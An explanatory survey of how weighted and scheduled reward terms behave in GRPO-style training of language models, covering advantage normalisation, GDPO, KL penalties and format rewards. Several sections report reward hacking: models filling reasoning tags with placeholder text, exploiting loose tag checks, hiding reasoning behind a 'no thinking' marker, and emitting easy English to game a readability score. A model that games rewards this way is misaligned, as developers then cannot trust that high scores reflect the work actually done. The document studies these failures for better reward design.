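# Side effects of composite and changing reward weights in reinforcement learning for language models

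## How a weighted sum of rewards trains a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring texts that the model writes and adjusting the model to make texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often want each text to have several properties, such as a right answer, a layout that a program can read, a reasonable length, and perhaps reasoning that a second model judges to be sound. They usually score each property separately, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The weights are an unreliable guide to what the model will prioritize. A model trained on such a sum may neglect the term with the largest weight, score well without doing the task, or acquire habits that no term measures. Some developers also change the weights during training, so it matters which of these side effects come from combining rewards and which come from changing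 the weights.

### One training step

The model under training is the *policy*, written π: for any prompt x it assigns a probability to every possible response y. In a step of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the policy first writes several responses to the same prompt, say a maths problem. These responses are *rollouts*. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, its report on the reasoning model of that name, used 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per step. A program or a judge model then gives each rollout i a reward R_i, and GRPO turns the rewards of a group of G rollouts into *advantages*:

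$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

A rollout has a positive advantage if it scored above its group's average. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens (word fragments) of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Once a rollout's probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old value, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move it further, which keeps each step small.

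The baseline is the group's average reward, so points that every rollout earns cancel out. If all the rollouts score the same, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The advantage is also a single number for the whole text. When a rollout scores above average because its answer is right, training also reinforces all its other features, including its tone, its language, and whether it checks its work.

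Some recipes subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. *Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that carry out long research tasks, explains that its scores come from a judge model whose verdicts vary slightly, and that dividing by a small standard deviation would magnify this variation.

### What developers put into the sum

With several terms, the reward for a response becomes a *composite reward*:

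$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

One of the r_k is normally the *main reward*, which scores what the developer most wants. The others are *auxiliary rewards*. The coefficient w_k is the *nominal weight* of r_k.

Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, trained a model to solve maths problems in few tokens. Their main reward gives a fixed amount when an automatic checker accepts the final answer. A length reward rises linearly from zero for an empty response to a maximum at a target length, then falls back to zero at twice the target. A format reward is given for tags that separate the reasoning from the answer, and the checker takes the answer from between those tags. The team tried weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.3 for length, then swapped them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the first setting gave 87.34% accuracy at an average of 93.5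 tokens, and the second gave 85.37% at 92.3 tokens. Before this training, the model scored 83.55% and used 258.4 tokens. Changing the ratio of the weights fourfold therefore moved the average length by only about one token. A term's *effective influence*, meaning how far it moves the policy at a given step, depends on how much the rollouts differ on that term as well as on its coefficient.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different mixture of rewards to train agents to use software tools safely. Correctness has no simple check in this setting, so a judge model compares the four rollouts of a group in pairs. Each rollout gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie, for a total between 0 and 3. A format reward of 0 to 2 keeps the agent's output machine-readable. There is also a length penalty, which for a turn of L tokens is zero up to L₀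 = 400 and (L − L₀)/L₀ beyond that. The formula has no visible weights, but the ranges of its terms act as weights. A turn of 800 tokens loses one point, as much as losing a comparison with another rollout. Before training, one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, averaged 1,172 tokens per turn on a test of harmless tasks. The penalty for a turn of that length would be 1.93 points, nearly two thirds of the judge's maximum score.

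Auxiliary terms can also protect qualities that would decline under the main reward alone. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards long answers for factual recall, precision and truthfulness, with three weights that sum to one. It adds a general quality score at a weight of 0.1 to keep the text readable, along with terms for format and length.

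### The penalty for drifting

Every scoring rule has errors, and a policy that trains hard enough on one will move towards texts that exploit them. The common brake is a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

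The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one rarely produced. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Substituting the formula for π* shows that, for any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

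For a weighted sum, the exponential splits into a product with one factor, exp(w_k r_k/β), for each term, so each reward multiplies the odds that the starting model gave to a response. Suppose β is 0.25, a correct answer adds 1 to the weighted sum, and a tidy format adds 0.5. Correctness then multiplies a response's odds by e⁴, about 55, and tidiness multiplies them by e², about 7. If the starting model produced tidy wrong answers to a hard problem 60 times as often as untidy right ones, the optimal policy would still produce them about eight times as often, even though correctness has twice the weight. Multiplying all the weights by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

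Real runs only approximate this optimum, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the reward separately for each prompt, so the effective penalty for drifting from the reference model also varies by prompt. In *DeepSeek-R1* the penalty coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy, which let the model move further each time. *ReAG* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about images with accuracy and format rewards, omits the penalty because it constrains exploration and requires a second model in memory. The formula is therefore best read as showing the direction in which a composite reward pushes the model, not as predicting where a given run will stop.

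### Ways of combining the terms

In a plain sum, each term pays regardless of the others. Developers who dislike that can multiply terms together. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) scores a response as

$$R = m_{\mathrm{lang}}\, g_{\mathrm{fmt}}\,(0.5\, r_t + 0.5\, \bar r_a),$$

where r_t is the task score and r̄_a the mean of the auxiliary scores. The format gate g is 0 or 1 and the language multiplier m lies between 0 and 1, so a response in the wrong format earns nothing, however good its content.

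A *conditioned term* r_k counts toward the total reward only when another term r_l reaches a threshold t. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) write this as r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise. A typical use is a brevity bonus that only correct answers can receive.

The choice changes which rollouts a step reinforces. Take four rollouts, with one point for a correct answer and one for a tidy format:

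| Rollout | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage | Format pays only if correct | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, tidy | 2 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 | 2 | +1.51 |
| Correct, untidy | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, tidy | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, untidy | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |

The sum gives a correct but badly formatted answer the same advantage as a wrong but well-formatted one, and this loss of information affects how much influence each weight can have. The product gives the correct but badly formatted answer the same negative advantage as an answer that is both wrong and badly formatted. Only the conditioned reward gives it a higher advantage than the wrong but well-formatted answer, but with that reward the model learns nothing about format from a problem that no rollout solves.

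Large reward functions combine weighted components with gates. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward function for a model that transcribes documents. It has thirty-four weighted components and a length gate that multiplies seven of the content scores. The developers use only the gate for outputs that are too short, because an outright penalty could give an empty output a higher reward than half a page of text.

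Weights may also change over time. *Fixed weights* stay the same for the whole run, although the terms they multiply can still change. Hammoud and colleagues, for example, held their weights constant while shrinking the target length. A *weight schedule* is a rule, chosen before training, that sets the weights according to the training step. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) used a summed reward with many parts for two epochs (passes through the data), a coarser one for two more, and a reward for success alone in the last epoch. *Adaptive weights* depend on statistics from the run itself. One method tested in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets the strength of the length penalty for each prompt according to how often the model gets that prompt right.

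DeepSeek's work from January 2025 is an early case in which developers added rewards and then changed the mixture during training. The first model, R1-Zero, trained on an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This lowered performance slightly, which they accepted in exchange for readability. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and they used rewards from models of human preference only in the final 400, because longer training on those rewards risked *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without the quality they are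 meant to measure. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), from December 2025, describes a recipe that still combined an outcome reward with a language-consistency reward and also included a length penalty.

### Three side effects

A *shortcut* is a kind of response that raises the reward without having the quality the developer meant to reward. A plain sum encourages shortcuts when an auxiliary term is easier to satisfy than the main one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward for a tool-using agent in which correctness was one of five terms, and the agent could earn the behavioural points even when its answer was wrong. A single reward can also produce shortcuts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on the outcome alone skipped the reasoning and cut its responses to almost nothing. Rewarding the reasoning steps replaced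 this shortcut with another, because without a length penalty the responses grew without limit. Only the full mixture kept their length stable.

A *suppressed term* is one whose score stalls or falls in the mixture but would have risen without some other term. To test for suppression, researchers can repeat the training with the other term removed. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) ran this test on a penalty for reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the CL-bench benchmark from 22.8 to 24.6 without the penalty but lowered it to 20.91 with the penalty, so the main term was the one suppressed. According to Liu and colleagues, suppression can also occur when one objective is much easier than the rest, because the model often concentrates on that objective whatever the weights.

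An *unintended generalisation* is a change in an *untargeted trait*, a property of responses that no reward term specifies. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is one example. Another comes from agents trained by Agarwal and colleagues, which could write an explicit safety check in a marked block of text before acting. No term rewarded the block itself, although the judge could read it. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote an average of 88 tokens of such text per turn on harmful tasks, and afterwards it wrote none. Even so, its refusals of harmful tasks rose slightly, from 86% to 89%. The length penalty is a likely cause of the lost checks, since the same training cut the model's turns on harmless tasks from 1,172 tokens to 262. But the judge's preferences also shaped the model during training, and separating the two effects would require a matched run without the penalty.

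## Why a stated weight does not set a term's influence

When Hammoud and colleagues swapped the weights on correctness and length, the average answer length changed by about one token. Weights can have so little effect because GRPO only compares rollouts with one another. If all the rollouts score the same on a term, that term doesn't affect the comparison, whatever its weight.

### From the weight to the advantage

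Write r_{k,i} for the score of rollout i on term k, and r̄_k for the group's average on that term. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the advantage splits into one contribution per term:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R} = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)}{\sigma_R}$$

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the weighted sum within the group. Each term raises the advantage of some rollouts and lowers that of others. The typical size of its contribution (the root mean square over the group) is

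$$I_k = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R},$$

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the term's own scores. I_k is the term's effective influence. All the terms in a group share the denominator, so the balance between two of them depends only on the products w_kσ_k. A term with twice the weight and half the spread of another has the same influence.

If a share p of rollouts passes a pass-or-fail term, its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). This is largest when half the rollouts pass and falls to zero when all or none do. As an illustration, suppose a reward gives one point for a correct answer and one for a tidy format, and the model improves at both:

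| Stage | Correct | Tidy | Spread of correctness | Spread of format | Format : correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.50 | 3.6 : 1 |
| Middle | 20% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 : 1 |
| Late | 50% | 98% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.28 : 1 |

The weights are equal throughout, but format has 3.6 times the influence of correctness at the start and less than a third of its influence at the end. Raising the weight on correctness to 3.6 would make their influence equal at the start, but by the late stage correctness would have about 13 times the influence of format. The mixture therefore changes even when the stated weights are constant, and the timing depends on the model's progress. In an experiment that compares fixed weights with scheduled ones, the mixture changes in both conditions.

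The percentages in the table describe a large number of rollouts, but real groups are small. If 2% of answers are correct, 72% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and format is the only term that varies within those groups. Suppose another group has one correct but untidy answer, eight tidy wrong ones and seven that are neither correct nor tidy. The correct answer and the eight tidy wrong ones each total one point, so all nine get the same advantage of +0.88.

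Terms also vary together, which the formula for I_k leaves out. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the correlation between a term and the advantage in the limit of large groups. If s_k = w_kσ_k is the spread of the weighted term and X_k is the sum of its covariances with the other weighted terms,

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{s_k^2 + X_k}{s_k\,\sigma_R}.$$

For unrelated terms, X_k is zero and a term's correlation with the total reward equals I_k. If a term tends to rise with a more influential one, its correlation with the total is higher. If the two conflict, that correlation can turn negative, and training then favours rollouts that score worse on the weaker term. With two terms, this happens when the correlation between them falls below −s₁/s₂, where s₁ is the smaller spread. It can happen with unequal weights or graded scores, but not with two equally weighted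 pass-or-fail terms like those in the table, because a correct answer always totals at least one point and a wrong answer at most one.

Ichihara and colleagues observed this kind of imbalance when they trained small models to translate from English into Japanese. Their reward added BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, to jReadability, which measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. In the run they plot, the readability score varied more than the accuracy score throughout training. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of the "translations" were simple English, which scored up to 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

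In the matching experiment on Chinese, the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. A large penalty for such outputs cut the share to 1.2%, so the increase required a flaw in the readability score as well as that score's greater spread. Normalising each score separately, which put both on a common scale, also prevented the increase. Even without the penalty, only 5.6% of outputs were then in another language.

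### Groups in which the weight cancels

If every rollout in a group ties on the main reward, only the auxiliary term can tell them apart. Let C be the shared main reward, λ the auxiliary weight and s_i the auxiliary score. Then R_i = C + λs_i, and

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

When every response in a group earns the same main reward, dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels the auxiliary term's weight. A coefficient of 0.01 then gives the same advantages as a coefficient of 10, as long as the spread stays well above the tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this for a method whose main reward is agreement with the group's majority answer. The coefficient cancels in unanimous groups, but generally not in groups that disagree. The same nominal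 weight therefore works roughly as the developer intended on problems of medium difficulty, but makes no difference on problems that are very easy or very hard for the model.

*Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) stops dividing by the group's standard deviation because of its effect on very easy problems. The paper's reward gives correct answers slightly less as they grow longer. When every answer in a group is correct, these small deductions are the only differences in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them. Two correct answers that score 0.99 and 1.00 end up as far apart as a wrong answer and a right one that score 0 and 1. The updates then go toward shortening answers to problems the model already solves.

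In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied the opposite case, in which every rollout fails. The agents were Qwen3 models in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks that gives a reward of 10 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. An auxiliary reward encouraged the agents to predict what they would see next. At each step, it equaled λ times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the total auxiliary reward could never exceed λ. With λ = 0.1, that maximum is one hundredth of the reward for success.

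Wang tried this auxiliary reward under the usual normalisation with λ at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and every run failed, ending with a success rate between 0% and 1%. A matched run without the reward reached 49.5%. The largest advantages in all-fail groups had magnitudes between 7 and 9, with no trend across the tenfold range of λ. They were this large because the program normalised individual steps, up to 200 per group, and a single outlier among 200 values can lie many standard deviations from the mean. The collapsed agents predicted their next observation perfectly but used all 50 steps without completing the task. As they drifted towards familiar, predictable situations, they succeeded less often, which produced more all-fail groups and further increased the auxiliary reward's influence.

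λ cancels exactly only when nothing else in the reward varies. Wang's agents also received a penalty for invalid actions, so λ would matter if the penalty and the prediction reward had similar spreads. The baseline runs had the same penalty and did not collapse, which suggests that the prediction reward caused the collapse.

### Normalising each reward separately

If unequal spreads distort the weights, an obvious remedy is to equalise the spreads before applying the weights. Ichihara and colleagues did this in September 2025, with equal weights. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), a weighted version with an additional step.

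In their example, two rollouts answer the same question, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1, so its total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 2, and for 1 and 2. A rollout that earns both rewards when the other earns neither therefore gets no more credit than one that leads by a single reward. The six possible combinations of totals produce only two results, equal advantages when the totals tie and ±0.71 when they differ.

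GDPO computes the advantage in three steps:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation: A_{k,i} = (r_{k,i} − r̄_k)/σ_k.
2. Multiply by the weights and add: A_i = Σ_k w_k A_{k,i}.
3. Subtract the mean of all the A_i in the batch, which covers many prompts, and divide by their standard deviation.

In the example, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41, because the better rollout gets 0.71 from each reward. The third step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. The step also enlarges the advantages when few groups have any spread. For example, it doubles them when there is a single reward that varies in only a quarter of the groups.

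After the second step, any term that varies within a group has an influence of exactly w_k, measured on the scale of the normalised scores, whatever its original range or pass rate. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GDPO essential for rewards with very different scales. TRL, an open-source training library, now offers GDPO as a single setting.

GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, still leaves some ties. Liu and colleagues also give an example of three rollouts that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no learning signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, although Liu and colleagues say its advantages would be non-zero. The two sets of scores are mirror images with the same spread, so their normalised values cancel exactly. Normalisation also can't create a signal from a reward that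 doesn't vary within a group. If 2% of answers are correct, 72% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, so the model learns only about format from them.

### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must choose the right function and fill in its parameters. They trained the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question and five runs of each method. The format reward was 1 if the output had all the required fields in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward compared the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with a reference answer, on a scale from −3 to 3. The two rewards had equal weights, but the correctness reward's range was six times as wide as the format reward's.

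The models then took the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. The averages over five runs were:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
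| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO scored higher than GRPO in every comparison. The gains were modest, at 2.6 points in accuracy and 4.3 in format for the 1.5B model, and 1.7 and 0.6 for the larger one. The 1.5B model learned most of the format with both methods, even though the two rewards had different ranges. GDPO also mostly did better in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which pair correctness with a length limit.

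Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, independently compared GRPO and GDPO on writing code with a seven-term reward. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and averaged the share of problems solved across four benchmarks. The two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion GDPO scored 48.88% and GRPO 47.28%. The benefit of separate normalisation appears to depend on the reward and the model.

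### Leaving out the standard deviation

The 0% in the table above is the most surprising result of the experiment. Besides *Long-MDR*, the recipes that drop the division include a variant called Dr. GRPO and, as Liu and colleagues note, DeepSeek-V3.2. In the tool-calling runs, this variant learned to make correct calls about as well as GRPO, but its format was worse than the untrained model's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the algebra suggests a more specific cause.

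Within one group, dividing by σ_R scales every term's contribution by the same factor, so omitting the division cannot change the balance between terms. Ichihara and colleagues prove that a term's correlation with the advantage is the same with or without the division. In their Chinese experiment, the version without the division produced non-Chinese text 70.7% of the time, about as often as GRPO.

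Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, σ, changes how much each group counts relative to the others. For a pass-or-fail reward, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) writes a group's update under GRPO as σ·Δs, where Δs is the difference between the average update directions of the passing and failing rollouts. Without the division, the same algebra gives σ²·Δs, so groups with little spread in their rewards count for much less relative to other groups than they do under GRPO.

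Two hypothetical groups of four rollouts from the tool-calling task show the effect of GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In the first group, all four rollouts make equally good calls, but only two follow the required format. In the second, all four follow the format, but two make perfect calls and two score −3 for correctness. With the division, the advantages are the same size in both groups. Without it, they are ±0.5 in the first group and ±3 in the second. The division therefore lets the format reward produce advantages as large as those from the correctness reward when rollouts tie on correctness. Losing this effect would explain the missing format, and a rerun with the correctness score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 would test that explanation.

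The same amplification caused Wang's agents to fail. Removing the division by the standard deviation, with nothing else changed, raised their final success rate from about 1% to 51.6%, level with the baseline. A run with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward no longer did harm, but it didn't help either. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when a small term rewards something the model needs to learn, as format was for NVIDIA's models, and does harm when the developer meant the small term only as a background hint.

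The division also amplifies noise, which is why *Long-MDR* left it out. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving it out improved both the quality and the variety of responses when scores came from a learned model of human preference, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that, other things being equal, the minimum variance of a prompt's normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so a prompt with a quarter of the reward variance has four times the minimum update variance.

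Comparing GRPO with GDPO does not show whether the balance between terms within a group or the scaling between groups mattered, because both change. Hu and colleagues' own method is a cleaner test of the scaling, because it keeps the weighted sum and changes only the denominator. They point out that the variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances of its terms, so the term with the largest scale can determine the step size almost by itself. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total, although it has little correlation with the other two. Their method replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which does not depend on scale. This cannot alter the balance between terms within a group, yet at 7 billion parameters it raised the average score from GRPO's 47.28% to 51.49%, a larger gain than GDPO's.

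### Terms that are nearly finished

Separate normalisation has a drawback late in training. A *saturated term*, one that nearly every rollout satisfies, has a small spread. Its influence fades under GRPO as the model learns to satisfy it, but GDPO divides by that small spread and so restores the term's influence in every group that still contains a failure.

In a group of 16 rollouts where 15 pass the format check, the mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the one failure gets a normalised score of −3.87 and each pass gets +0.26. The program on the project page, NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO*, uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 15 instead of 16, so the failure gets −3.75. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives a general formula that gives the same figure. Groups with a failure become rarer as the model improves (at a failure rate of 1%, about 15% of groups have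 one), but a lone failure in a group of 16 still gets −3.87.

Suppose the terms in a mixture have equal weights, eight of the 16 rollouts are correct, and the only untidy rollout is one of those eight. The figures for GDPO leave out the batch step, which would rescale them all by the same factor.

| Rollouts | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO, format pays only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 correct and tidy | +1.13 | +1.26 | +2.13 |
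| 1 correct but untidy | −0.88 | −2.87 | +0.12 |
| 8 wrong but tidy | −0.88 | −0.74 | −1.88 |

GRPO treats the correct but untidy answer the same as the wrong answers, while GDPO pushes it down nearly four times as hard as the wrong ones. GRPO always ranks rollouts by their weighted sum, so any format weight below the correctness weight would put the correct answer ahead. Under GDPO, the format weight in this group would have to fall below 0.48 to do the same. The weights in GDPO control the typical size of each term's contribution, but they do not determine which of two rollouts ranks higher.

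There is some evidence that this matters in practice. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on correctness and a length limit. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 47.8% before training to 33.2% with GRPO and 42.6% with GDPO. When they kept GDPO's normalisation but reduced each term's weight as its average score approached the maximum, accuracy reached 49.9%. The average answer also grew from 487 tokens to 856, as expected if the length term, already near its maximum, had been keeping answers short. Stage-aware weighting, another adaptive method for handling saturated terms, reached 47.4%.

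Wang's household agents no longer collapsed when the prediction reward was normalised separately and its contribution capped at λ, but they finished only 27.9% and 32.1% of tasks in two runs, against an average of 44.1% for the baseline. *What Broke & Why* reports, from the logs of a single project, that four variants of separate normalisation failed to beat a baseline that kept correctness dominant. One of the four ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence about the method, but the diagnosis for the first variant, which had five reward terms, was that the other terms had diluted correctness. Ichihara and colleagues' theory predicts some dilution. When K unrelated terms are normalised separately and weighted equally, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.45 for five terms.

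*What Broke & Why* recommends giving auxiliary rewards only when the answer is correct. The last column of the table applies this condition to the format reward. The correct but untidy answer then has a slightly positive advantage and the wrong answers have clearly negative ones, even though the weights are equal and the rewards are still normalised separately.

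## Format rewards and the shortcuts they invite

Format is one of the easiest things to reward, because a short program can score a response's layout without checking whether the answer is right. A model can often earn the reward just as easily, without doing any of the work the layout is meant to show.

### What a format check looks for

The usual layout puts one pair of tags around the reasoning and another pair, or a LaTeX box, around the final answer. *SATQuest* (2025), which trains models on logic problems, includes the code for two typical checks. One gives 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, in any order. The other searches for a reasoning block followed by an answer block and gives a score equal to the share of the text that this pattern covers, so text outside the blocks lowers the score. Neither check examines the text inside the tags, so a response made of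 four tags with nothing between them would get full marks from both.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, found many such shortcuts when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Under their early rules, the model skipped the reasoning block or put its reasoning in the answer block. Sometimes it filled the reasoning block with the original question or with phrases like "thinking process here". The team then required each tag to appear once and in the right order, with an answer that the program could extract. They also required genuine reasoning, which is much harder to check by pattern matching.

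A loose format check can fail even when training very large models. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trains a trillion-parameter model, the initial check required only a single opening tag. Responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat, and the developers found that the model was exploiting the loose rule. They switched to a check that required both blocks to be closed and the response to end immediately after the last tag. Removing the check entirely can also cause problems. In *Think Twice* (2025), which trains a model to judge responses in two steps, doing so let the model write minimal text and skip the intended reasoning.

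A response's tags can also fail to match its content. Some developers give a higher reward for a correct answer without a reasoning block, to save tokens on easy questions. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes how a model can produce the marker for "no thinking" and reason in the answer anyway. A single cap on the length of such answers catches few cases, because a cap high enough for hard questions leaves room for hidden reasoning on easy ones.

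### Why models usually learn format first

The right format is the same for every prompt, so every group in which only some rollouts follow it pushes the model in the same direction, whereas the steps to a correct answer differ from problem to problem. Format also tends to vary more than correctness early in training, so it has more influence at equal weights. The exception was the tool-calling model that never learned the format when its training left out the standard deviation.

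A separate format reward is often unnecessary because the main reward already depends on the format. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer between the answer tags and 0 for everything else. With a suitable prompt, the untrained model already followed the layout with high probability, and it quickly became more reliable. *InftyThink+* (2026) makes the same argument for a model that reasons in several rounds, where a program must parse each round to build the next prompt. A malformed round ends the attempt, so the task reward already penalises it.

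### A bonus or a gate

Developers who want an explicit format term can add it to the score or use it to cancel the score when the format is wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* added accuracy and format with equal weights. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and format 0.1. *LeTS* (2025) uses the same weights but gives no reward if the format is wrong. Under all three schemes, a model that guesses wrong on a multiple-choice question still earns the format reward if it formats its answer perfectly. A pure gate multiplies correctness by format, so the same wrong guess earns nothing.

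| Reward | Expected reward of a tidy guess | Share of the maximum | Correct but untidy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 1.25 | 63% | 1 out of 2 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, added | 0.325 | 33% | 0.9 out of 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, zero if the format fails | 0.325 | 33% | 0 |
| Pure gate | 0.25 | 25% | 0 |

A format reward does no harm once every rollout earns it, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. But it can 
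hurt training when the better way of solving the task is also more likely to break the format. *FrameThinker* (2025) reports this problem in a model trained to answer questions about long videos by requesting particular frames. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model stopped requesting frames and answered immediately, because a malformed request could lose it the entire reward.

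In a hypothetical case, a guess is right 25% of the time and always follows the format. An attempt that requests frames breaks the format 40% of the time, earning nothing, and is right half the time otherwise. If a correct answer earns 1 and there is no format bonus, the attempt earns 0.30 on average and the guess 0.25. With a format bonus of 1, the attempt earns 0.90 and the guess 1.25. The guess earns more at any bonus above 0.125. *FrameThinker* dropped the format bonus because an invalid request already ended the run without an accuracy reward.

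The tool-safety reward of Agarwal and colleagues gives format an unusually large share. The format term checks only syntax, such as invalid tags, wrong nesting and text outside the permitted blocks. It contributes up to 2 of the 5 possible points, or 40%, and the judge's score contributes up to 3. Leaving the length penalty aside, a malformed run that beats all three of its rivals gets 3 points, the same as a perfectly formatted run that beats only one.

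That share overstates the format term's influence later in training. If the judge ranks four rollouts without ties, their scores are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, so their standard deviation stays at 1.12 even as the model improves. The format scores have a standard deviation of 1 when half the rollouts get full marks and half get none, but 0 when all are well formed. The format term therefore has almost as much influence as the safety term at first, but none once every rollout is well formed.

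A gate stops rewarding well-formatted wrong answers, but it can leave a weak model with nothing to learn from. Suppose 20% of early rollouts are correct, 10% pass the format check, and the two are independent. Only 2% then receive a reward, and at that rate, as before, 72% of groups of 16 contain no success. If the program rewarded correct answers in any format, only 3% of groups would contain no success. If the reward were an equally weighted sum of correctness and format, only about one group in 200 would have identical rewards and so nothing to learn from. When a gated group does contain a success, it also contains an average of about three correct but badly formatted answers, which training makes less likely along with the wrong ones.

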